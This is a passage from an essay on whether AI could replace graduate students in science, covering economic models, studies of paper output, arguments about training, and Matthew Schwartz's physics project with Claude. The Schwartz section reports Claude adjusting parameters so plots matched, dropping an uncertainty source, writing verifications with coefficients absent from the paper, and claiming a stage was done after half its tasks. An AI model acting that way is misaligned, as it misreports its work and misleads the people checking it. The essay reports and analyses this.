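More spending can also relieve a bottleneck. Jones estimates that each dollar of research and development returns at least $5 to society, and he thinks countries invest far too little. If AI doubled the progress from each dollar, and the progress remained as valuable, the return would be at least $10. A government that responded by doubling its research budget would get four times the progress in Jones's model.

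This argument for larger budgets follows from Jones's figures, but he does not predict that governments will act on it. He calls research funding a difficult political problem, and he values AI partly because it would stretch budgets that are likely to stay too small. Governments that have passed up a return of $5 may also pass up one of $10. Any extra money would go mainly to work AI could not do, because in Jones's model the tasks that remain hard take a growing share of spending. In a biology laboratory, that could mean more students doing experiments.

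### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that laboratories mostly produce papers, and that publishing more papers has not sped up progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on every measure they could find, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the "production-progress paradox".

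Their evidence comes from several kinds of study:

- Bloom and colleagues divided the rate of improvement in a technology by the research effort behind it. For computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy, each researcher contributes less than before, so steady progress takes more and more researchers.
- Park and colleagues used citations to identify "disruptive" papers, which later authors cite without also citing the older work behind them. The number of breakthroughs stayed roughly constant while the number of papers soared.
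- Matt Clancy looked at how recent Nobel-winning work was. In 1970, about 90 per cent of the papers describing it were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the figure was about 50 per cent.
- Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones as about equally important, although far more people and money had gone into science by then.

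All of these measures have weaknesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Citation habits have changed, and AlphaFold does not score as disruptive on Park and colleagues' measure. Nobel committees may be taking longer to recognise good work. Epoch AI objects that Bloom and colleagues attribute all productivity growth in the economy to research, when research may explain only about half of it. This objection weakens their economy-wide result, but probably affects their computer chip result less.

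Together, the studies make a good case that science gets less progress from each researcher than it used to. They don't show that science as a whole has slowed down, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is less clear. The first conclusion still matters for AI, because in Jones's model, if each advance makes the next one harder to find, a sudden improvement in AI speeds up growth more at first than later. AI would have to keep getting better or cheaper to maintain the gain.

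Whether AI would narrow the gap between papers and progress depends on what caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that science publishes too much. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, and when there are too many, they rely on the famous ones and miss new ideas. Universities also reward scientists for publishing more papers, which favours safe projects. If they are right, an AI that helps everyone write papers faster would make the problem worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

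Jones's older explanation, the burden of knowledge, suggests a larger gain, since an AI that has read everything should lighten that burden. It might even help with the volume of papers by finding the one obscure result that matters to the clotting project. Both explanations could be partly true, and none of the studies above was designed to distinguish between them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons to expect harm. They found errors from machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A typical error is testing a model on the data that trained it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. In their *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) described this error to two US senators and advised them to fund the checking of research rather than efforts to persuade scientists to use more AI.

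They also worry that answers can drive people out of a field. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that students stopped studying it. He thought interesting questions remained, but few people could follow his written proofs, and newcomers saw little credit left to win. An AI that proved hundreds of theorems might have the same effect on many fields at once.

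### What 41 million papers show

The largest study of AI's effect on science so far is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. The team trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent.

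The scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

However, their papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how widely batches of papers spread out. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less widely than batches of other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working in parallel without building on each other's results. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data.

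The study is weaker evidence for the production-progress argument than it appears from these numbers. Hao and colleagues counted someone as an AI user if they had published a paper that used AI. A scientist with 30 papers has more chances to qualify than one with 3, so some of the difference in output would appear even if AI had no effect. The result held when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which strengthens the evidence, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect.

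The narrowing may not have harmed science as a whole. AI papers cover less ground than other papers, but they were a tiny fraction of the total and may have added to other research without replacing any of it. If AI users gave up other topics to write these papers, the loss would be real, but we can't tell from the size of the spread alone whether they did. The measured spread may also be too small, because a language model may rate papers that describe the same methods as more similar than their subjects are.

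Papers that used AI had fewer junior authors, such as students and postdocs. They averaged 1.99 authors who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The difference in established scientists was much smaller, with 3.58 on papers that used AI and 4.01 on the others. This pattern could arise because AI replaced junior people or because AI users chose projects that needed fewer people at the bench. Most of the papers date from before large language models, and the AI in them was usually a statistical method that somebody had to run, so an AI with research-grade judgment could have quite different effects.

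More recently, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed papers on arXiv, where scientists post their work before journals review it. The number of papers grew fastest in AI itself. Papers did not contain more results than before, measured by figures, tables and theorems, and errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022. Output per author had risen, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. However, counting theorems doesn't measure their importance. If AI let someone replace ten small results with one large one, Brand's count would fall.

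A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more broadly that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, whereas Amodei and others are forecasting what very different AI could do. AI agents have since solved open problems in mathematics, which strengthens that objection because solving them is progress by any normal standard. Thurston's experience is still relevant, because a field can have its answers and lose the people who understand them. But the claim that AI mainly adds more papers no longer fits mathematics. It remains more plausible in biology, where a result usually needs an experiment.

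### If AI could replace researchers, it could replace most other workers

Epoch AI argues that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs. It looked at 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged whether each required only abstract reasoning. Abstract reasoning was enough for 6, such as writing papers and grant applications, but for only 1 of the 5 most important. The others required skills such as handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples or directing a study. Because an AI with all these skills could easily do many ordinary jobs, Epoch AI expects AI to take over much of the general workforce before it fully takes over research.

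Financial incentives support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development. A company with an AI that could do both kinds of work would earn more by selling it for uses outside research and development.

This argument is strongest for laboratory science. Mathematicians don't handle toxic materials, and AI was solving major open problems in mathematics while people still ran most shops and offices. A PI also doesn't need an AI that can do the whole job. Under Jones's condition, an AI that did all of a student's analysis but none of the bench work would be worth buying, and it could arrive long before the AI that Epoch AI has in mind.

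If Epoch AI is right about laboratories, the bottlenecks would be different by the time AI could replace a biology student. People make the reagents, build the instruments and put up the buildings, and AI would be doing much of that work too. Epoch AI expects AI to speed up science mainly by automating this work, and less by replacing researchers. The biology laboratory's spending on materials and equipment would then fall along with its spending on desk work, and the speed-up could go well beyond the 1.4 to 3.3 times that free desk work allows.

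Wages would also change. If AI had taken over most office jobs, a student who would once have left for industry might accept a smaller stipend to stay. The same AI would then be a worse bargain for the PI under Jones's condition.

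## The argument that training people is a purpose of the work

Jones's condition compares an AI with a student by how much research each does for the money. Many scientists object that a doctorate is also supposed to produce a scientist. Their objection combines two independent claims that need different evidence. The first, about value, is that a student's development matters in itself, so laboratories should take on students even if a machine would get the results sooner. The second, about consequences, is that people learn research judgment by doing routine work, so replacing students now would leave science short of capable PIs later.

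### A talk at New York University

*The Last Astronomers*, a feature in *Science* (Sokol, 2026), describes a September 2025 talk in New York University's physics department, during which a guest speaker left an AI agent running. The agent, Denario, came from a group at the Flatiron Institute, a privately funded centre for computational science. As he talked, it searched journals, proposed ideas, analysed data and wrote papers, which appeared on the screen behind him. Some looked plausible and others were obviously silly. The speaker told the audience, mostly graduate students, that nobody needed graduate students any more, because an AI could give the answer within an hour.

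Matthew Daunt, a seventh-year doctoral student, found the talk bizarre. Even Denario's best papers did not look very useful to him, and the remark about students made him angry. David Hogg, a computational astrophysicist at both the university and Flatiron, remembers Daunt saying "I'm not cattle" when they met straight after the talk.

The episode led Hogg to write a white paper, which he posted in February 2026. About 100 people emailed him within a few days. Some disagreed, but many thanked him for raising in public what they had been discussing over coffee.

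### Hogg's case for people as ends

In *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026), Hogg assumes that AI will become as good as people at analysing data, so his case doesn't depend on AI doing bad research. He starts from premises that he hopes most astrophysicists share. One is that a person has to do something new and write it up to become an astrophysicist, because reading about the subject and taking classes aren't enough.

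Another is Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends and never merely means. Hogg takes this to imply that a PI should give a student a piece of work because the student will benefit, and not just because someone has to do it. He dislikes hearing that AI does a task "better than a graduate student", because students should be doing the tasks in question, such as writing code and reading papers. He suspects that ordinary grant proposals are unethical, because they promise results from students' labour.

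His most controversial premise is that astrophysicists don't do astrophysics to find out the answers. He argues that anyone able to get a PhD in the subject could earn enough elsewhere to pay several astrophysicists, who would find the answers faster than one person could. Those who do the research themselves must therefore want to do it. He also argues that astrophysics has no "clinical value", meaning that nothing practical depends on its results, such as whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old.

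Kant's principle gives stronger grounds for rejecting bad ways of employing students than for employing students at all. A PI who buys AI instead of replacing a student who graduates is not using anybody as a means. Hogg therefore needs the premise about motives, which is weaker. He admits that it assumes scientists are rational. It is also little evidence of why taxpayers fund telescopes, and they may well want the answers.

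Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Sokol that she loves "to chase the truth". She thinks it would be narcissistic to hide the truth so that people could have the pleasure of discovering it. But she would ideally like AI to stop improving while people still have to choose the questions and interpret the answers.

### Two policies that Hogg rejects

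Under the policy Hogg calls "let-them-cook", AI would conceive, carry out and write up most projects, and people would read and discuss the results. Hogg accepts that this would produce new knowledge and that the public could still enjoy it. He objects that people who only read results would stop being astrophysicists, and that the teaching of astrophysics would end too.

Hogg would like people and AI to work side by side but doubts they could. He estimates that an AI could finish a project about 10^5 times as fast as a capable team, and that the computers American astronomers already control could run about 10^4 copies. That would be up to a billion times one person's output, far more than anyone could read, check and cite. Hogg acknowledges that good project ideas might run out before output reached that level, but AI would still do nearly all the research.

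The opposite policy, "ban-and-punish", would forbid all but the most menial uses of AI and penalise scientists who broke the rule. Hogg thinks that enforcing it would be impossible or would take up much of astronomers' time, because AI's work is getting harder to detect. The policy would also waste funders' money and restrict academic freedom, which he thinks students deserve as well as professors.

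Hogg has no full alternative, but he likes a colleague's rule of thumb that researchers should use AI only as they would use a colleague who is not a co-author. They might ask such a colleague to help find a paper or speed up some code, but not to write their introduction. If laboratories followed this rule, AI would replace little of a student's work, however cheap it became. Hogg doubts that the field could agree on any such rule, let alone enforce it.

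### Putting a price on training

Jones's condition can include the value of training. Let *V* be what a year of a student's training is worth to whoever pays for it. The research then effectively costs *w* − *V*, and AI is worth using only when

*m*(*w* − *V*) / *Hµ* ≥ 1.

An AI that scores 5 when training is given no value falls below 1 once training is worth more than 80 per cent of the student's cost, which is about $46,000 a year for the OHSU student. With a cheaper or better AI, training would have to be worth even more to bring the score below 1.

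A funder might value training highly. According to Hogg, Germany's Max Planck Society supports astrophysics explicitly because it trains people for technical jobs, and most people with astrophysics PhDs go into fields such as technology, finance and engineering. A PI gets little of that benefit and so has less reason to consider it.

Data & Society predicts that if research no longer needs students' labour, scientists will have to choose to mentor them even though it makes the work slower. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, the deputy director of Garraffo's group, already faces that choice. He told Sokol that he could turn much of what he discusses with students into prompts and get results much faster. He had not wanted to mention this in front of the students, and was not sure he wanted to work that way.

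### Alice and Bob

Minas Karamanis, a cosmology postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the claim about consequences in a blog post, *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026). He imagines a new professor who gives two students, Alice and Bob, similar projects. Each project would take the professor a month or two and should take a beginner a year.

Alice reads papers with a pencil in hand, gets stuck on the coordinate system and writes a script that produces meaningless plots. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, fix his code and write his paper. Their weekly meetings with the professor sound alike, and each publishes one sound paper. By the end of the year, Alice can sense when something is wrong with a plot, while Bob is still a beginner without the agent.

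Karamanis doesn't think anyone can remove the useless parts of this work in advance, because students may find out only years later which afternoon of debugging taught them something. He uses AI agents himself, but he worries about students who use them before they have learned to do the work.

Karamanis cites Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who supervised the AI model Claude through a theoretical calculation and had a publishable paper in two weeks. Claude's first draft looked professional, but it contained invented coefficients and plots that Claude had adjusted to look right. Karamanis argues that Schwartz caught the errors because he had done similar calculations by hand for decades, and that Bob would have missed them.

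Karamanis's parable assumes, rather than shows, that Bob learned nothing. The closest measurements come from medicine and teaching. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After the doctors began using AI, their detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This suggests that a skill people have already learned can fade, whereas Bob's problem is closer to what medical educators call "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never learn the skill.

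*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), which discusses never-skilling, also describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor made its students work through the reasoning themselves, whereas Bob's agent did it for him. The students were tested right after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later. But it suggests that students could use AI heavily and still learn, if the AI leaves the reasoning to them.

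### Knowledge collapse

Bob's choice mainly hurts Bob. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to study what would happen to a whole community if everyone had Bob's incentives.

In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. In the clotting project, general knowledge would include how stored blood behaves, and the particular case might be Monday's odd samples. A student who works out what happened on Monday gets an answer for the project and adds a little to what the field knows about storing blood. The student makes the effort mainly for the answer, and the added knowledge is a by-product that benefits other people. If AI supplies the answer, the student has less reason to make the effort, and the by-product is lost.

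Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, *c* what one generation's efforts add to it, and *d* the error that builds up as the world changes. The next generation inherits knowledge with precision *X*′, where

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *c*) + *d*.

For example, if *d* is 0.1 and each generation adds 5, knowledge stays at 5. If AI leads people to add only 2, it falls towards 3.6. In the full model it would fall further, because an answer about a particular case is worth less to people with little general knowledge, who then make even less effort.

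How far knowledge falls depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut back on effort when its reward falls. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34 per cent. Below 4, knowledge settles at a lower level and disappears only if the AI's accuracy rises without limit. Above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, and every community does once AI is accurate enough. Acemoglu and colleagues find that more accurate AI benefits people up to a point and harms them beyond it, so they suggest that regulators could limit its accuracy.

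Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the paper presenting the model does not estimate this elasticity, although the result depends on it. They add that people might put the effort they save into harder problems, which could increase general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its main results. In a laboratory, the obvious older generation is the PI, who can insist that students learn.

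According to the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), compulsory training also makes collapse less likely because it limits how far people cut their effort. A doctorate should have this effect if students do the work themselves.

The AI in the basic model never discovers anything general, which makes the model a poor fit for science. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add new knowledge, as it can when a computer can check a proof. Knowledge then never falls to zero. More accurate advice still reduces it by discouraging people, but a large enough contribution from AI could outweigh that loss. On this account, mathematics, where AI has been solving open problems, looks much safer than a field in which results are slow to check.

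In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models training that is closer to a doctorate. Novices learn by working beside an expert. They have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so they work in exchange for their training. AI that does routine tasks makes that work less valuable. Output rises at first, but the best experts may take fewer novices. More novices would then learn from weaker experts and later pass on weaker skills.

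Growth can slow in Ide's model even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. If the same thing happened in science, total student numbers could hold steady while the best laboratories trained fewer people. But if AI saved supervision time, the best experts could take more novices, and growth would speed up. Models like these can show only which effects are possible, and nobody has yet tracked where displaced students go.

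### AI writing in dissertations

There is better evidence on how many students let AI do some of the work. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) covers about 226,000 people who completed STEM PhDs at American universities between January 2019 and May 2026. The sample includes nearly all such graduates in the life, physical and mathematical sciences, and 85 per cent of those in engineering.

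The team ran every dissertation's abstract through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and checked a random sample of full dissertations to confirm that the abstracts were representative of the full texts. They then used LinkedIn profiles to find where the graduates went to work.

Pangram, an AI-text detector, found no AI writing in dissertation abstracts from before 2023. The share of abstracts with AI writing was 1.7 per cent in 2023, 18.8 per cent in 2025 and 29.4 per cent in the first five months of 2026, according to Li Huiyu's report in *China Science Daily* (2026), which draws on a *Nature* news story. Mathematics and computer science had the highest share, at 36 per cent. Gross told *Nature* that Pangram classified 90 per cent of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-written. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

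Among graduates who had also done their first degree in the United States, those with AI-written abstracts were 17 per cent less likely to go into academia and 16 per cent more likely to go into industry. The link with academic jobs was weaker for graduates who had done their first degree abroad. Gross and colleagues compared people from the same programme and year, so differences between universities or fields can't easily explain the gap.

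The study doesn't show that these graduates lost any skill by using AI, as the team acknowledges. Gross suggests that students who plan to leave academia may use AI more because they don't expect anyone to judge them by their dissertation. This is plausible because students usually write up in their last months, when many have already chosen a career. Industry also pays better and has more jobs.

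Whether graduates get jobs is a poor measure of their ability, and whether AI wrote their prose is a poor measure of how much of the thinking they did. A student might do every experiment and calculation and then have AI write the abstract, while another might write the abstract for an AI analysis they didn't understand. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* raises the possibility that scientists do enough of their thinking outside writing that they would lose little by having AI write for them. Testing this would require giving graduates research problems to solve without AI, ideally after randomly assigning them to train with or without it.

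### Whether students could learn more from different work

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, argues that much of the work students now do teaches them little. In *Large language models are not the problem* (Peiris, 2026), she gives the example of running an existing analysis on a new dataset and publishing the result. PIs with large grants have an incentive to recruit many students for such projects, because more students mean more papers. Each student then gets less attention and learns "to execute rather than to think".

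If Peiris is right, Hogg is defending an ideal that many laboratories had abandoned before AI arrived. Peiris would start by improving supervision and rewarding quality over quantity. But she accepts that scientists often develop intuition by doing routine work, so she and Karamanis disagree mostly about how much of that work is useful.

pracheeac, in *Free the PhD*, proposes a different doctorate for the life sciences. The author, a former faculty member, writes that students spend much of their first two years reading their way to the edge of a field, and get only a handful of chances to practise choosing an important problem. AI could do much of the reading and summarising. Students would spend the time deciding which unknowns matter most and designing studies that would be informative whatever the result.

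A reader of the essay replied that AI had given them citations to papers that don't exist, and that a beginner can't easily spot these. Better models may make up fewer references, but a beginner would still struggle to notice that a summary had missed the most important paper.

A student may also need years to find out that a question was badly chosen, whereas a failure in code is often obvious within seconds. Choosing 20 questions on paper might teach little if the student never finds out which were good. The proposal looks most promising in fields where AI can complete a small project in days, because the student could then see how all 20 turned out. Experiments in biology would usually be too slow for this.

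The claim about consequences is also little help in working out how many students science needs. A PI who always has four students, each for five years, trains 24 in a 30-year career, and only one has to become a PI to keep the number of PIs constant. Laboratories could therefore train far fewer people without running out of PIs. They would have fewer candidates to choose from, though, and nobody knows at the start which of the 24 will have the best judgment.

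### Where results save lives

Hogg and Karamanis both make an exception for research that helps people directly. Hogg accepts that there "might be room for debate" in sciences with clinical value, where benefits to patients could outweigh harm to researchers. Karamanis writes that a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be invaluable whether a person or an AI found it.

This is a large exception. Much of biology is basic science, but funders often pay for it in the hope of treatments. If the clotting project might one day help people with a bleeding disorder, it would be hard to tell them to wait longer so that a student could learn. The claim about value is therefore strongest in fields such as astrophysics and pure mathematics, which are also where AI could replace the most labour.

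The claim about consequences deserves more weight because patients would suffer if biology ran short of good PIs in 20 years. A funder would have to weigh faster results now against that later harm, and the right choice depends on whether biology will still need human judgment by then.

### If AI's judgment becomes better than people's

When people tell Karamanis to wait for better models, he replies that stronger AI will be able to tackle more problems but will still need supervision from someone who understands the physics. This is reasonable for an AI that makes the mistakes Schwartz caught, but it gives no reason to think that people will always be the better supervisors. If AI became better than experienced PIs at choosing questions and noticing wrong results, a shortage of PIs would no longer slow science down, and the claim about consequences would be much weaker.

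Until then, training students is a kind of insurance. Suppose a doctorate and the postdoc years that follow take ten years. If universities stopped admitting students in 2027 and restarted in 2032 after realising that AI's judgment had stalled, the first new PIs would be ready in 2042. Because restarting takes so long, it makes sense to keep training some people even if AI will probably overtake them. This reason for training people weakens as the evidence for AI's judgment improves.

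Science might still need people who can answer for the results. Hogg argues that AI can't take responsibility for a paper, and Peiris worries about research in which nobody understands the whole chain of reasoning. But answering for results might require far fewer scientists than work in laboratories today, and they might need a different education from Alice's.

Hogg compares astronomy to novels and poetry, and thinks it is good for people to write those as well as read them. On that view, a student could be worth supporting even if AI were better at research and had already solved the student's problem. Funders would then be paying for education and culture, and they might support fewer students than they do when they also need the students' research.

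## Whether AI can do a graduate student's problem-solving

Karamanis retold Matthew Schwartz's calculation with Claude as a warning about supervisors who can't spot an AI's mistakes. Schwartz's own account, *Vibe physics* (2026), is a detailed record of an AI attempting a project that a PI would normally give to a student. He ran the experiment in the last two weeks of December 2025 and published the account on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

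### A project for a second-year student

Schwartz explains that first-year doctoral students in theoretical physics at Harvard mostly take classes. In their second year they begin research with well-defined projects, often follow-ups to earlier papers, for which the methods already exist and success is almost guaranteed. From the third year they work on open-ended problems. They choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes find out that the original question was wrong.

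He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second-year project because AI models could already do the coursework. He reasoned that if a model failed on a project where he could check every step, it would certainly fail on one that needed creativity and good judgment.

The project was about collisions between electrons and positrons. The particles produced fly out in different patterns, and physicists summarise the shape of each pattern in one number, the C-parameter. They have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. The theory of the strong nuclear force should predict the same distribution, but the exact calculation is too hard, so physicists approximate. The standard approximation stops after the first few orders, and it gives nonsensical results at a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder. Fixing this requires adding up the most troublesome terms from every order. The field still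 lacked a complete treatment, and Schwartz was confident he could produce one himself.

He first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then tried coaching Claude, under rules that allowed him only to send it text prompts. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini that he had also obtained with text prompts.

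Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each wrote a plan. Schwartz had them merge the plans, and Claude split the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. It worked through the tasks in order and saved a summary of each in a file so that it could look up earlier results. Each stage took 15 to 35 minutes. Schwartz had to watch for shortcuts, since Claude reported that it was ready for the second stage after doing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

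### A professional-looking draft with a wrong formula

The draft looked right at first, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match without working out why they disagreed. One plot needed a band showing uncertainty from three sources, but Claude dropped one source because its effect looked too large, then smoothed the curve. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with a simpler calculation, it wrote supposed verifications with coefficients that were not in the paper.

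The worst error was in the paper's central formula, on which all the later results depended. The formula splits the calculation into separate factors for different kinds of radiation. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and it looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first. He then spent hours confirming the error. He told Claude what to do in two sentences, and it then derived the missing factor and got the calculation to work.

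Claude also did not know which checks would expose its mistakes. Physicists in this field routinely confirm, for instance, that a prediction does not depend on an arbitrary energy scale in the calculation and that it agrees with simpler results wherever both apply. Each such check revealed errors in the equations or the code. Schwartz had to name the checks, but Claude then did each in about five minutes. He thinks a student who did not know how to do them might have needed two weeks for each.

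He also used other models as checkers. GPT solved the hardest integral, and the models often caught one another's errors. But in a few places Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed terms, so he could not rely on their agreement.

Schwartz's paper took 110 drafts, 36 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) and more than 40 hours of computing on a local machine. It contains a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test. The correct version of its main plot looks much like the false one, so a reader without his training would have had little reason to prefer either.

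### How much time Claude saved

The paper took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months alone without AI. By these figures, working with Claude was between 6 and 11 times as fast as working alone, and at least 26 times as fast as working with a student.

On the same figures, a student would have delayed the paper by 7 to 21 months, an extreme case of the slow returns Rosenfeld describes.

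However, these are calendar times, and a PI may care more about hours. A PI who met a student for an hour a week over a year would work about 50 hours on the project, while two weeks of full-time work with Claude would take about 80. Students also need help between meetings, which could push the first figure above 80, but a PI who replaced the student with Claude might not save any time.

All of this rests on one expert's judgment. There was no control, since nobody gave the same problem to a student and Schwartz did not do it by hand. He also picked a problem he knew he could solve, which made errors easier for him to find than they would be in unfamiliar research. But even if he would have needed only half the time he estimates, Claude still made him at least three times as fast.

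### The forecast for March 2027

Schwartz rates AI by the stages of a doctorate. He thinks models reached first-year level around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any Harvard course, and second-year level by December. He expects them to reach PhD or postdoc level around March 2027, "by blunt extrapolation".

He does not show his calculation, but the dates fit AI advancing by one year of study every four months. At that rate, it would reach the end of a five- or six-year doctorate between December 2026 and April 2027.

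Two data points four months apart are weak evidence for a trend, and Schwartz's forecast assumes that progress will stay steady through the next stage, for which he has the least evidence. That stage is different in kind. Coursework and second-year projects come with a question and a way to check the answer, while later projects often have neither. Schwartz thinks AI mainly lacks "taste", a sense of which directions will be fruitful, and he does not know how AI will acquire it.

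### Thirty integrals

By the summer of 2026, Schwartz had stopped trying to make Claude work like a student. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), Schwartz describes looking instead for problems that suit what current models do well. These problems often hold up researchers in one field because they don't know that mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists already have a method for solving them, according to a Chinese news report on the project, DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026).

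Zinner (2026), in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, points out that the first job Schwartz gave Claude was one he might have given to a student. Claude had to combine methods from several papers and reproduce the published results. Some of the papers had code, in four different programming languages, and others had none. Claude reproduced the results of one of Schwartz's own papers in about 20 minutes, whereas his original code had taken him weeks. It also found a better algorithm that he had not known about.

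This work grew into BootLoops, a collection of programs for exact calculations that an AI agent can run and extend. Its main test so far has been Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. Solving one of the hardest can be enough for a doctoral thesis, DeepTech reports. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) gives exact formulas for 30 integrals, 15 already known and 15 new. Schwartz set the targets and the standards. Claude planned each calculation, ran the programs and wrote new ones where none existed, about a hundred for these integrals alone.

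The test for accepting a formula is strict. Let *F*(*s*) be the formula, where *s* stands for the masses and momenta of the particles, and let *I*(*s*) be the value of the same integral from a separate numerical method. The formula passes only if

|*F*(*s*) − *I*(*s*)| / |*I*(*s*)| < 10^−30

at points that played no part in deriving it. A wrong formula would have to match the right answer to thirty digits by chance. For the 15 known integrals, Schwartz and Claude also compared the results with the published formulas, but only at the end, and all 15 agreed. As Schwartz notes, passing the test is strong numerical evidence and falls short of a mathematical proof.

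Claude's mistakes in December had gone undetected because a plausible plot was hard to tell from a correct one. A wrong integral fails this test at once, so nobody needs to spend hours reading it. The programs also compute every number, so no result depends on the language model's arithmetic or its judgment that the result is right.

DeepTech reports that Claude tended to stay with the simplest integrals, those whose answers involve only logarithms and similar functions. Schwartz still had to push it towards elliptic functions, where very few people had succeeded.

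### Thirty-six manuscripts in eighteen fields

Claude pointed out that many Feynman integrals have the same form as integrals that statisticians use to compare hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10. To find the probability of this when the coin's bias *x* is unknown, a statistician integrates *x*^8(1 − *x*)^2 over all values of *x*. The expression being integrated is a product of polynomials raised to powers, as it is in those Feynman integrals. With more complicated data, biologists usually estimate such integrals by random sampling, but Schwartz could now compute some of them exactly.

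Over three months, he and 19 collaborators selected from about 400 candidate problems and drafted 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, according to DeepTech. Zinner notes that they are still verifying all 36, so the count is much better evidence of how fast Claude can produce work than of how good the work is.

Outside physics, Schwartz could no longer judge the results himself. One calculation tested the theory that chance alone explains the changing mix of tree species in a forest. An ecologist had written the necessary equation in 2005, but it was too laborious to solve for a large forest. Claude solved it for one in Panama and found that the mix changes 4.5 times as fast as chance alone can explain. Schwartz took the result to James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, who admired the technique but told him that many ecologists would meet the result with "a shrug", because they already knew that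 chance alone did not explain the changes. O'Dwyer suggested subtracting the effect of chance and studying what was left, and the two built a new model from that.

DeepTech reports that the population genetics project went much the same way. Claude solved a formula from 1992 exactly, but the Harvard biologist Michael Desai found the question of limited interest, though he thought the mathematics was impressive. He suggested looking at pairs of neighbouring mutations. Claude analysed 5.7 billion pairs in the genomes of 113 Gambians. Gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one, could explain about 95 per cent of the departures from the standard model.

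Another project did not need such a change of direction because its question was already clear. Schwartz and two economists had an AI system rerun the programs behind 4,452 papers from five leading economics journals and compare nearly every number in the published tables with the new results. In preliminary checks, 3,460 papers had at least one number that did not match. This does not show how many of the mismatches matter, but few research groups could have afforded to pay people to make the comparison.

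These results are hard to place on Schwartz's scale. A second-year student could not compute 15 new integrals of this difficulty. Yet Zinner reports that Schwartz found Claude unable to help with deep conceptual questions, and that an expert had to redirect almost every project outside physics before it became interesting. A person learning to do these integrals would probably also learn which ones were worth doing. AI has learned to do them without gaining much of that judgment, so it could calculate at PhD level without doing research at that level.

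Schwartz has since been a visiting researcher at Anthropic, although BootLoops is his own project and works with other companies' models. His affiliation is a reason for some caution about his general impressions of Claude. It matters less for the integrals, which anyone can check with a short program.

### Calculations and proofs that other people chose

Because Schwartz looked for problems that suited Claude, his successes may not be typical. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, publicly challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), he writes that Claude did so within a month. It calculated, to nine loops, how particles scatter in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Each extra loop makes the calculation more accurate and much harder. He had chosen the problem because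 it needed an enormous amount of computation, even though researchers knew in principle how to do it.

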